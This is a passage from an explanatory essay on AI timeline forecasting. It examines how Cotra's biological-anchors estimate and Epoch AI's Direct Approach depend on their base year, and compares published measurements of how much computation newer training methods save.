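Cotra assumes that researchers would have a great deal of training data. By the rule in her worked example, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If each one is a year of experience, as in her long-horizon hypothesis, that comes to about 6,500 years for each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Cotra expects human interaction to supply only a tiny proportion of this data. The rest might come from many copies of the model competing and cooperating in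 rich simulated worlds, though in 2020 she could point to only a very small-scale example. Designing those worlds would take research, so by assuming they are available, she counts part of what researchers would have to invent as "data" rather than "algorithms".

Running the environments also takes computation. Cotra expects this to take substantially less than running the model, and for the hypothesis based on evolution she counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems. If simulating a world rich enough to produce general intelligence took more computation than simulating the creatures in it, the estimate would leave out most of the computation required.

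Freezing the data at its 2020 quantity, rather than assuming as much as needed, causes a worse problem. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. In the formula behind the Chinchilla rule, with Epoch AI's value of 411 for B, that much text leaves a loss of about 0.25 above the floor, however large the model. By Epoch AI's formula for the judge, a typical person could then tell the model's writing from an expert's after about 470 tokens. Epoch AI's range for how long the two must remain indistinguishable starts at 2,000 tokens. If the loss formula holds that far, no amount of computation would reach the target with GPT-3's quantity of text. The infinite requirement would result from the decision to freeze the data and would not measure the quality of 2020 architectures or optimisers.

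Allowing unlimited data, by contrast, can make the estimate too low. "Requisite data" could include millions of pages of worked reasoning by a later AI model, and a 2020 network trained to imitate them might need far less computation than one trained on ordinary text. To rule this out, a forecaster can restrict the data to what people had produced by 2020, or to what they could have produced in the years allowed for adaptation.

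Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive also requires forecasting the available data. Davidson suggests that a fuller framework would measure progress towards human-level AI in both computation and data, with more or better data making up for less computation. He also notes that the amount of high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years. If a forecast tracks only software and physical compute, the compute requirement can therefore be met years before anyone has the data to train the model.

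## Tracing how a published estimate depends on its base year

After deciding what counts as a 2020 method, a forecaster still has to check whether a published number depends on 2020 methods. A figure labeled "with 2020 algorithms" could come almost entirely from facts about brains, in which case it would be much the same with any other year in the label.

A reader can go through the calculation one input at a time and ask what value the forecaster would have used for a base year of 2010 or 2030, knowing everything else they knew. Inputs that keep the same value don't depend on methods. For each input that changes, the reader can then work out how much of the change carries through to the final number. The base year is different from the year of writing. A better count of the brain's connections, for example, would change an estimate, but it would change the 2010 and 2030 versions equally.

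### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's distribution suits this check because she shows nearly every step. Three of her six hypotheses, with 65% of the weight between them, use one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, and H is the effective horizon in seconds. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, each lasting one horizon.

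F starts from an estimate of the brain's computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that the brain has about 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each of which fires about once per second and does about one FLOP of work per firing. That gives 10^15 FLOP per second, a figure that doesn't depend on any AI method. Cotra then raises it tenfold, to 10^16, to allow for how sophisticated architectures seemed "as of 2020".

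The parameter count P is calculated from F, the FLOP per second needed to run the model. If networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass and make 0.1 to 10 passes per second, a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second has between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra settles on about 3 × 10^14. The FLOP per parameter depends on the base year because it describes the networks people were building at the time, whereas the number of passes per second comes from human reading speeds, human reaction times and the firing rate of synapses.

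K and α come from past training runs. With the values in her worked example (K = 1,700 and α = 0.8), the model needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points, so each second of horizon requires about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. Her three horizon categories each span three orders of magnitude and together run from one second to about 32 years.

| Horizon | Median length | Product of the central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
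| Short | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 FLOP | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 FLOP | 10^38 FLOP |

She calculated her own medians by running the formula on a probability distribution for each input, which is presumably why they are 2 to 20 times lower than the simple product.

If existing networks did ten times more FLOP per parameter, P would fall tenfold and the training requirement would fall about sixfold. The number of FLOP per parameter would probably have been similar for 2010, because a simple network has always done about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It could be different for 2030 if designs that use only a fraction of their parameters in each pass became standard.

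A later base year can raise the estimate if the data rule changes. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had kept Cotra's data requirement for a model with 10^11 parameters but scaled data in proportion to model size from there, which is the Chinchilla rule in its simplest form. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would then need about five times more data than Cotra assumed, and so about five times more compute. The requirement "with 2022 algorithms" would be higher than the one "with 2020 algorithms" because the forecaster had a better measurement of how networks use data, not because algorithms had gotten worse.

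### Anchors that skip the model

Two of Cotra's hypotheses make no assumption about the model's size. They start from an amount of computation that nature has already spent.

The lifetime anchor is the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up. Cotra raises this by three orders of magnitude, an adjustment whose size she calls somewhat arbitrary. One of her reasons reflects the AI methods of the time. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Another reason, unrelated to AI, is that her adviser Paul Christiano had found that human technologies cost roughly three to five orders of magnitude more to make than their natural counterparts. She also notes that babies may be born with useful assumptions about faces, language and physics, which a model would have to learn.

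The evolution anchor multiplies the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons appeared by the computation per second of all the animals alive at a typical moment. Cotra treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm performing 10^4 FLOP per second, and assumes 10^21 of them were alive at once, which gives 10^41 FLOP. She thinks researchers could beat evolution fairly easily, for instance with smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability, but she keeps the median at 10^41. She does so partly to make up for computation she may have missed, such as that of the precursors of neurons, and partly to keep the anchor above her long-horizon hypothesis, which assumes a more efficient search. Her distribution does include a long tail of smaller values.

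That median doesn't depend on any fact about 2020. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* re-estimates the computation from the calories animals consume and from the energy their brains use, with upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Neither estimate uses any information about AI, but a forecaster who adopted one would still label it "with 2020 algorithms".

The genome anchor uses the same formula as the first three hypotheses, with horizons of one to 32 years, and has a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Its parameter count comes from biology, but its data rule comes from existing networks.

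### What developers could already afford

Cotra also uses the fact that nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train and cost about $1 million. If that much computation had been enough for a transformative model, she reasons, some company would probably have trained one already. She therefore assigns about zero probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and discounts those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts towards the top of that range. At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion.

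This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's, and less than 5% of any other hypothesis's. The lifetime anchor's median rises from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

The cut-off is the input most clearly tied to a date. It would have to be lower for 2010, because developers had tried much less compute by then, and higher for 2026. If the largest runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, they now use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A forecaster who thinks none of them has produced a transformative model would set the cut-off there, measured in FLOP with 2026 algorithms.

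The last inputs are the weights. Cotra gives 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to short horizons, 10% to the genome, 30% to medium horizons, 15% to long horizons and 10% to evolution. She leaves the remaining 10% for a requirement larger than any anchor. The weighted average of the six medians' exponents is about 34.6, so the middle of her distribution is between 10^34 and 10^35 FLOP.

These weights also depend on the base year, because short-horizon training relies on techniques such as human feedback, which were immature in 2020 and would have been even less mature in 2010. Moving ten percentage points of weight from short to long horizons raises the average exponent by about 0.8, a sixfold increase in FLOP.

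| Input | Would a 2010 or 2030 base year change it? |
|---|---|
| Brain's computation, 10^15 FLOP per second | No |
| Passes through the network per second | No |
| Tenfold increase from brain to model | It should, but most of the evidence behind it would stay the same |
| FLOP per parameter in each pass | Hardly for 2010, possibly for 2030 |
| Data needed per parameter | Yes, though not always downwards for later years |
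| Range of possible horizons | The top end, based on human generations, would not change |
| Weights on the horizons | Yes, towards shorter horizons in later years |
| Lifetime computation, 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Three orders of magnitude added to it | Partly |
| Evolution's computation, 10^41 FLOP | No |
| Cut-off from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP | Yes |

### The objection that the year hardly matters

In February 2026 David Schneider-Joseph, a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, argued that the year in Cotra's estimate has little to do with the state of AI in that year. He says Cotra estimated AI to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, from reference points such as dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of the V100, a computer chip. He argues that most of these had little to do with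 machine learning algorithms, so they would have given nearly the same figure for "present state of ML algorithms" twenty years earlier or later. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reprinted the comment and asked whether everyone had just missed this.

The 2.5 orders of magnitude are more than the single order between brain and model in her formula. In her explanation to Filan, she goes down by a factor of ten, then up by a couple of orders of magnitude for the inefficiency of human designs, which roughly accounts for the difference. Schneider-Joseph objects to the second adjustment.

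He seems to be mostly right about that adjustment. The V100 does have a date, but that date reflects the state of chip technology. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2022 that human solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now. So a comparison between solar panels and leaves also depends on when someone makes it, for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

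Some of the evidence for the size of the model comes from AI. Cotra compared existing models with animals that have similar amounts of computation. She found that DeepMind's StarCraft player, which has roughly as much computation as a honeybee, seemed about as impressive as one. Her framework also implied that 2020 models should be much less capable than mice, which she thought matched what people saw. Nobody could have made these comparisons in 2000, and by 2030 there may be models large enough to compare with people directly.

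Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, relied on similar evidence in an earlier reply to a different critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI's computation need not resemble a brain's any more than its power consumption does. Karnofsky answered that he would take power consumption seriously too if AI improved steadily as power consumption rose and had begun to show insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power. But it is hard to decide what counts as insect-like. Astral Codex Ten raised this problem by asking "Impressive at what?" about the honeybee comparison.

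The adjustment matters a good deal because the model's size enters the formula twice, through F and through the number of parameters. Cotra estimates that increasing size by one order of magnitude increases training FLOP by about two. If the architectures of 2010 were ten times less efficient than those of 2020, the 2010 requirement should be about a hundred times higher. Data on dialysis machines would not reveal this difference.

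Schneider-Joseph's objection is weaker when applied to the whole calculation, since the data rule, the cut-off and the weights on horizons all depend on the state of AI. But even together they don't measure it. The cut-off affects only the low end, and the data rule could raise the requirement as methods improve. Only the weights on horizons move the middle of the distribution in the right direction, and Cotra set those by judgement. Image classifiers needed 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so a procedure that responded properly to its base year should give a much larger figure for 2012 than for 2020. Cotra's procedure might do this, depending on the weights, but its formula doesn't ensure it.

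Cotra's calculation depends heavily on what its author knew, whatever the base year, as an earlier forecast shows. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 FLOP per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected computers to match it. The computing power arrived on time, but human-level AI didn't. Moravec had left out training. Cotra's requirement is much larger because it includes steps that forecasters learned to include from deep learning, so a 1988 forecaster would have been unlikely to reach it.

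Yudkowsky's critique, which Astral Codex Ten summarises, is a fictional dialogue in which a character representing Open Philanthropy claims that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. Even if true, this would be weak evidence that the method handles its base year correctly. Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, effective compute doubles about 1.3 times a year, and software supplies about 0.4 of those doublings. If the method gave the same compute requirement in 2000 as in 2020, the 2000 forecast would wrongly include twenty extra years of software progress. Its date would still be only about six years too early, for example 2046 instead of 2052, and both dates are close to 2050.

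The error is easier to see as a disagreement over the requirement. In the extreme case, the method gives 10^34 FLOP whatever year someone uses it. A forecaster in 2026 can repeat the calculation and write "10^34 FLOP with 2026 algorithms", or divide the 2020 figure by the 700-fold improvement that a tripling every year implies, to get about 1.4 × 10^31. Both figures are supposed to describe the same training run. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the forecast dates differ by a little under three years, so each year of error in the label shifts the date by five or six months.

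That is small next to the 22 orders of magnitude in Cotra's distribution. Her label is best taken as a record of when she made her judgements about AI. Later progress can be counted from that date, though the right starting point could be several years earlier or later.

### A requirement read off a measured curve

The Direct Approach can be checked in the same way, and the base year matters much more to its result. Its target, human text, has no base year, but the estimate reaches that target using a curve that researchers measured by training models with particular methods.

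Epoch AI's median judge needs about 11,700 tokens when the model's loss is 0.01 above its floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with the constants they fitted, gives the computation:

0.01 = 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / T^0.28

The run that satisfies this with the least compute has a first term of about 0.0045 and a second of about 0.0055. Solving each term separately gives N ≈ 4 × 10^14 parameters and T ≈ 2.5 × 10^17 tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run needs about 6 × 10^32 FLOP. The number of parameters is close to Cotra's, although she started from synapses. The same steps give about 6 × 10^27 FLOP for a passage of 2,000 tokens and about 10^41 for 222,000 tokens. These figures leave out Epoch AI's later adjustments, including its allowance for the method being an upper bound.

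A different base year would change all four numbers in the scaling law, but not the judge's slowness, the confidence or the passage length. If a better method reduced both 406 and 411 by a fifth, the requirement would be about four times smaller. The requirement also depends on the slope. At 10^24 FLOP, the loss under the law is about 0.22 above its floor, and this gap has to shrink 22-fold to reach the target. With the measured slope, an exponent of about 0.154, that takes 8.7 orders of magnitude more computation. A method that was no better at 10^24 FLOP but had a slope of 0.17 would need 7.9 orders of magnitude more, or about seven times less computation.

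In this estimate, "with 2023 algorithms" refers to something other people can test. They can train a series of models with the methods of a given year, fit the curve and repeat the calculation. An estimate for 2010 would require experiments with that year's methods, because it can't be derived from the 2022 curve by adjusting for a few years' progress. The methods behind the published estimate are those of the experiments Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, so Epoch AI's label is about a year late. At a threefold gain per year, this could change the result by a factor of 3, while the choice of passage length alone changes it by 13 orders of magnitude.

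The run in the example would also be about a billion times larger than Chinchilla's, and the label means only that the curve describes 2022 methods at the sizes researchers tried.

### A personal estimate

Matthew Barnett, who developed the Direct Approach with Besiroglu, has also given a personal estimate of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, about a sixth of the result in the worked example. A personal estimate can include considerations that no formula contains, so a reader can't check its inputs one by one. To find out whether the estimate depends on its base year, the reader would have to ask Barnett what number he would have given for the methods of 2018 or 2026. If his answer changes by roughly as much as methods improved, the year is part of the estimate. If it stays at 10^32, the year only records when he made the estimate.

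A reader who takes the label literally has to convert Barnett's figure before comparing it with Cotra's. At the threefold yearly gain that Astral Codex Ten cites, 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms equals about 2.7 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is nearly the same as Cotra's genome anchor and about a tenth of her medium-horizon median. At the 30% a year that Cotra and Davidson expected, it equals only 2.2 × 10^32, about a twelfth as much.

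## Measuring how much computation newer methods save

Converting Barnett's figure from 2023 FLOP to 2020 FLOP required an assumption about how much training methods improved in those three years. Some researchers have measured such improvements by training models with old and new methods side by side, and others have estimated them from released models. Their results range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because the savings ratio itself varies.

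### The ratio between two scaling curves

A researcher who has the scaling curves of two methods can read off the savings ratio between them at any level of error. Suppose that after C FLOP of training the old method's error is (C/10^20)^−0.05 and the new method's is (C/10^20)^−0.06. Solving each for C gives approximately these figures:

| Error | Old method | New method | Savings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
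| 0.5 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10 |
| 0.25 | 10^32 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP | 100 |
| 0.125 | 10^38 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP | 1,000 |

The new method is the same in every row, but its advantage grows tenfold each time the error halves. A forecaster who measured a ratio of 10 at error 0.5 and applied it at error 0.25 would estimate that the new method needs 10^31 FLOP, ten times the correct amount.

If the old exponent is p and the new one is q, the savings ratio for an old-method run of C FLOP is

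S(C) = (C/10^20)^(1 − p/q)

With 0.05 and 0.06, the exponent is 1/6, so the ratio grows tenfold for every six orders of magnitude. It stays constant only if p equals q. On a graph with logarithmic axes, both curves are straight lines, and equal exponents make the new line a copy of the old one shifted sideways. If the exponents differ, the improvement is scale-dependent, meaning the savings ratio changes with the size of the run.

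The two invented curves cross at 10^20 FLOP. Below that, the new method is worse. A lab that compared it with an old-method run of 10^17 FLOP would find that the new method needed about three times more computation, and might well drop it. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest past advances took large amounts of computation to develop and validate. Conversely, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many changes look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

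### Retraining old and new methods

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving between 2012 and 2019 is about 1.7-fold a year. Their figure only measures savings at AlexNet's accuracy, which was easy for a classifier to reach by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated the rate for computer vision at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval from about 1.8-fold to 6-fold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from that rate and applies a separate multiplier, because progress in language or transformative models may not match progress in vision.

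Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether the curves are parallel for language models, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the computation needed to reach a fixed prediction loss. A newer way of encoding word positions made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function made it 1.17 times as efficient. Training with the optimiser AdamW was about 1.7 times as efficient as with plain gradient descent. Changing the learning rate schedule made little difference.

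LSTMs dominated language modelling before researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. In a direct comparison, an LSTM needed 7.9 times more computation to match the loss that a modern transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. Multiplying the separately measured gains of individual techniques had given a prediction of 21.7 times. Swapping one old part into a modern network seems to hurt more than the part's age alone would explain, perhaps because the part worked better in the network it came from. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of individual techniques will therefore tend to overstate the total.

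The scaling experiments trained LSTMs and transformers at about a dozen sizes, tuning the learning rate for each design. The loss above its floor was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. With these exponents, this ratio grows by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. A transformer with four components put back to roughly their 2017 form had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern one, so changing those components mostly reduced the computation needed by a constant factor.

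Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the step from the LSTM to the early transformer alone cuts the computation needed 352-fold. Their total reduction for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation is long. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the result changes if the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. If they keep the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value and change the line's slope around that point, the total saving ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If they change only the exponent, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but the formula then no longer matches the losses they measured. They add that hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs,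 so better settings might narrow the gap.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, quotes a total saving of about 21,400-fold from the same paper. That figure covers 2017 to 2025 and apparently comes from an earlier version of the paper, which shows that such totals can easily change.

Only a small part of the 3,360-fold gain counts as progress beyond "FLOP with 2020 algorithms". GPT-3 was a transformer, so 2020 methods already include the 352-fold step. The remaining gains are 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else, some of it older than 2020. Together they come to less than 10-fold by 2023, while the usual threefold a year would give 27-fold. The 2.6 includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. If GShard counts as a 2020 method, removing that factor too leaves about 5-fold. These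 figures omit better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and they apply at 10^22 FLOP, far below the largest runs of 2023.

The constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may also be wrong. Forethought cites two papers in which the savings are larger and grow with scale. They are 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one paper and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

### The Chinchilla step at large scale

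In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computation between model size and text. It favoured larger models and less text than the Chinchilla rule that replaced it. Gundlach and colleagues take the Chinchilla loss formula as correct and calculate how much computation a developer who follows the Kaplan rule wastes. Their formula gives these approximate values, of which the last three are extrapolations well beyond the runs behind either rule:

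| Run under the Kaplan rule | Savings ratio | Same loss under the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 1 | 10^19 FLOP |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 | 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 46 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10^30 FLOP | 11,000 | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^34 FLOP | 1.1 million | 9 × 10^27 FLOP |

The ratio grows because the Kaplan rule trains very large models on too little text. Applied in reverse, the formula converts Barnett's 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms into about 10^42 FLOP for a developer still using the Kaplan rule. The earlier conversion, which assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, gave 2.7 × 10^33 FLOP.

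Under the adaptation reading, those extra orders of magnitude disappear because the Chinchilla rule counts as a 2020 method. Under the frozen reading, they remain only if the frozen method includes the Kaplan rule, and it is unclear whether it does. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about a third of what the Kaplan rule prescribes for its training computation, and Gundlach and colleagues say they don't know which recipe many historical models followed.

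### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues held the training text constant, while Patel and Han (2026) varied it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Prediction losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

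At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed 12-fold, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the two changes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains again overstates the combined gain, giving 44-fold.

The result also depends on the benchmarks used. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the 2019 text, which consisted of web pages linked from Reddit. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions written like web prose, so much of the Pile may have been of little use for them. The Pile might have done better than the 2019 text on a coding benchmark.

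Patel and Han expect better data to matter less, and better recipes to matter more, at larger scales. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that found that the gains from data filtering shrink as computation grows. Many model improvements keep very large runs from breaking down, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP doesn't measure that benefit. So the 12-fold saving probably overstates what the newer text is worth at 10^26 FLOP, and the 3.7-fold saving probably understates what the newer recipes are worth.

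### Estimates from released models

No published retraining experiment comes near the size of a frontier training run. Other researchers therefore infer the savings from the test results, release dates and estimated training computation of models that companies have already trained.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold in total. Most "3 times a year" claims in forecasts are based on this estimate. After a later update to the data, the interval around the yearly figure runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

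The method assumes that software improves exponentially with time and is equally good at every laboratory on a given date. But laboratories differ, and those with better methods may also train the largest models. The statistics then can't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the computation. Parker Whitfill, who worked on the time-horizon forecast discussed earlier, has argued that this bias could be large, and Epoch AI says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

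A second estimate with the same first author measures capability more broadly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. They then assume that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the payoff from extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. They took k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a saving of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year. Among the models with the best methods for their date, whatever their size, it was about 9-fold.

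The estimate depends heavily on k, which was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A lower k implies that extra computation helps less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Matching GPT-5 with GPT-4's methods would take about 500 times GPT-4's computation using the average k, about 190 times using Llama 2's k, and about 6,300 times using Llama 3.1's.

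The formula also uses the same k at every date, so it assumes parallel lines. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress could change k and that savings might be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but say they lacked the data to test this.

The highest figures concern catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers reach a level of ability that others have already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for MIRI, an institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the computation used by the smallest training run that had reached it so far. That computation fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, his best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from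 2-fold to 200-fold.

Single models can distort these trends. At one score, the computation needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year because Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3, the first model to reach that score, about a week later with an estimated tenth of the computation or less. Scher doesn't think methods improved that much in a week. After a commenter suggested that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the result, he left both out. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

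The more serious problem for a 2020 unit is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training computation. Distillation saves computation for a company that wants to match an existing model, but it can't help anyone reach a level that no model has reached, because there is no teacher at that level. Scher includes distilled models on purpose, which seems right for measuring catch-up. But a forecaster who divided the computation needed to train transformative AI by 60 for each year since 2020 would be wrongly assuming that a transformative model already exists to serve as the teacher.

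### What the estimates hold fixed

The rates below are all savings per year, though they answer different questions.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Period and scale | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction loss | 2012–2023, extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP | 2.1-fold |
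| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Performance at predicting text | 2012–2023, released models | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Released models | 6-fold or 9-fold |
| MIRI | Index score already reached by another model | 2023–2025, released models | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The higher estimates generally count more kinds of improvement. Besides architecture and optimisers, they include choosing data to suit the tests, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and, in the last row, distillation. They also include gains from newer models thinking longer at run time, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. The retraining experiments exclude most of this and use small runs, where improvements that depend on scale have little effect. Both kinds of measurement are reasonable, but a forecaster who uses the 6-fold rate should check that the requirement it will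 be applied to leaves out fine-tuning and data selection, because otherwise some of the savings will be counted twice.

Close agreement between headline figures is not very reassuring. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three prominent estimates of the halving time: 8 months, based on training computation; 6 months, a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and 7.5 months, based on the falling price of running models. There is no obvious reason why the price of running a model should fall at the same rate as the computation needed to train one.

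Epoch AI estimates that newer methods improve efficiency about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It questions this figure because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, look fairly similar on paper, yet that rate implies a million-fold efficiency gain between them. It suggests that better data and scale-dependent improvements each explain part of the gap. A narrower comparison, of GPT-3 with a 2025 OpenAI model trained with the same amount of computation, gives 2-fold to 5-fold a year on a test of general knowledge. Because it starts from a 2020 model, this comparison is one of the more relevant ones for "FLOP with 2020 algorithms", though it covers only one test.

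The measured rate of improvement also depends on the year of the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more computation each time but no new methods. The developer's methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the savings ratio grows with the size of the run, but the ratio stays at two when they are compared with an ordinary transformer. A rate measured against 2012 methods therefore can't be carried over to a 2020 base year, and it may not continue if training runs stop growing.

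### Targets far beyond the tested range

Suppose researchers find that current methods save 100-fold over 2020 methods, compared with an old-method run of 10^25 FLOP, and that a forecaster wants to convert a requirement of 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Let the old method's loss above its floor fall with the 0.15 power of computation. The answer depends on the new method's exponent:

| New exponent | Savings ratio at 10^27 FLOP | Savings ratio at 10^34 FLOP | Requirement with new methods |
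|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 72 | 23 | 4.4 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 0.15 | 100 | 100 | 10^32 FLOP |
| 0.16 | 133 | 365 | 2.7 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 0.18 | 215 | 3,200 | 3.2 × 10^30 FLOP |

Between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, the second and third rows differ by a third. None of the observational estimates could detect a difference that small, and even a retraining experiment would have trouble if its measurements were noisy. Over nine orders of magnitude, the same difference in slope changes the requirement almost fourfold. Across the whole table, the requirement varies by a factor of about 140.

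Researchers can't take the exponents for the old and new methods from separate papers. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for a modern transformer, while Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla experiments gave 0.154 for transformers trained on different text with a different tokenizer. Using one of these exponents for the old method and the other for the new one would make a difference in data look like an enormous improvement that depends on scale. Researchers have to train both methods on the same text, evaluate them on the same test, and spend similar effort tuning each.

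Uncertainty about the floor is another difficulty for targets defined by loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, while a later reanalysis of their data, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated it at 1.8. The Direct Approach's median target is only 0.01 above the floor, so the gap between the two estimates is eleven times the target's distance from the floor. Both fits can describe the data well at the losses researchers have measured, but they differ close to the floor, where the forecast depends on them.

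A measured savings ratio is therefore fairly safe for converting a requirement within one or two orders of magnitude of the runs it came from. At 10^34 FLOP, a forecaster would do better to give a range that allows for slope differences too small for the experiments to rule out, and to state the size of those runs. The direction of the error is hard to predict. Better architectures have saved more at larger scale, so today's ratio may be too low, but savings from filtered data may shrink, and savings from distillation don't apply.

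Every row of the table also assumes that the old method's line stays straight all the way to the target. If it flattens out first, the old method can't match the new one at any size, and Gundlach and colleagues leave the savings ratio undefined beyond that point.

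## Judging whether 2020 methods could reach transformative AI at any scale

A forecast's main number can have the same problem. The phrase "10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms" refers to a quantity only if some amount of computation would have produced transformative AI with those algorithms.

If 2020 methods would need 10^60 FLOP to reach transformative AI, nobody could afford the training run, but a forecaster could still divide that figure by the efficiency gains from later methods and get a useful estimate. This doesn't work if 2020 methods could not reach transformative AI at any scale, because the requirement is then infinite and stays infinite after the division.

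### An error curve with a floor

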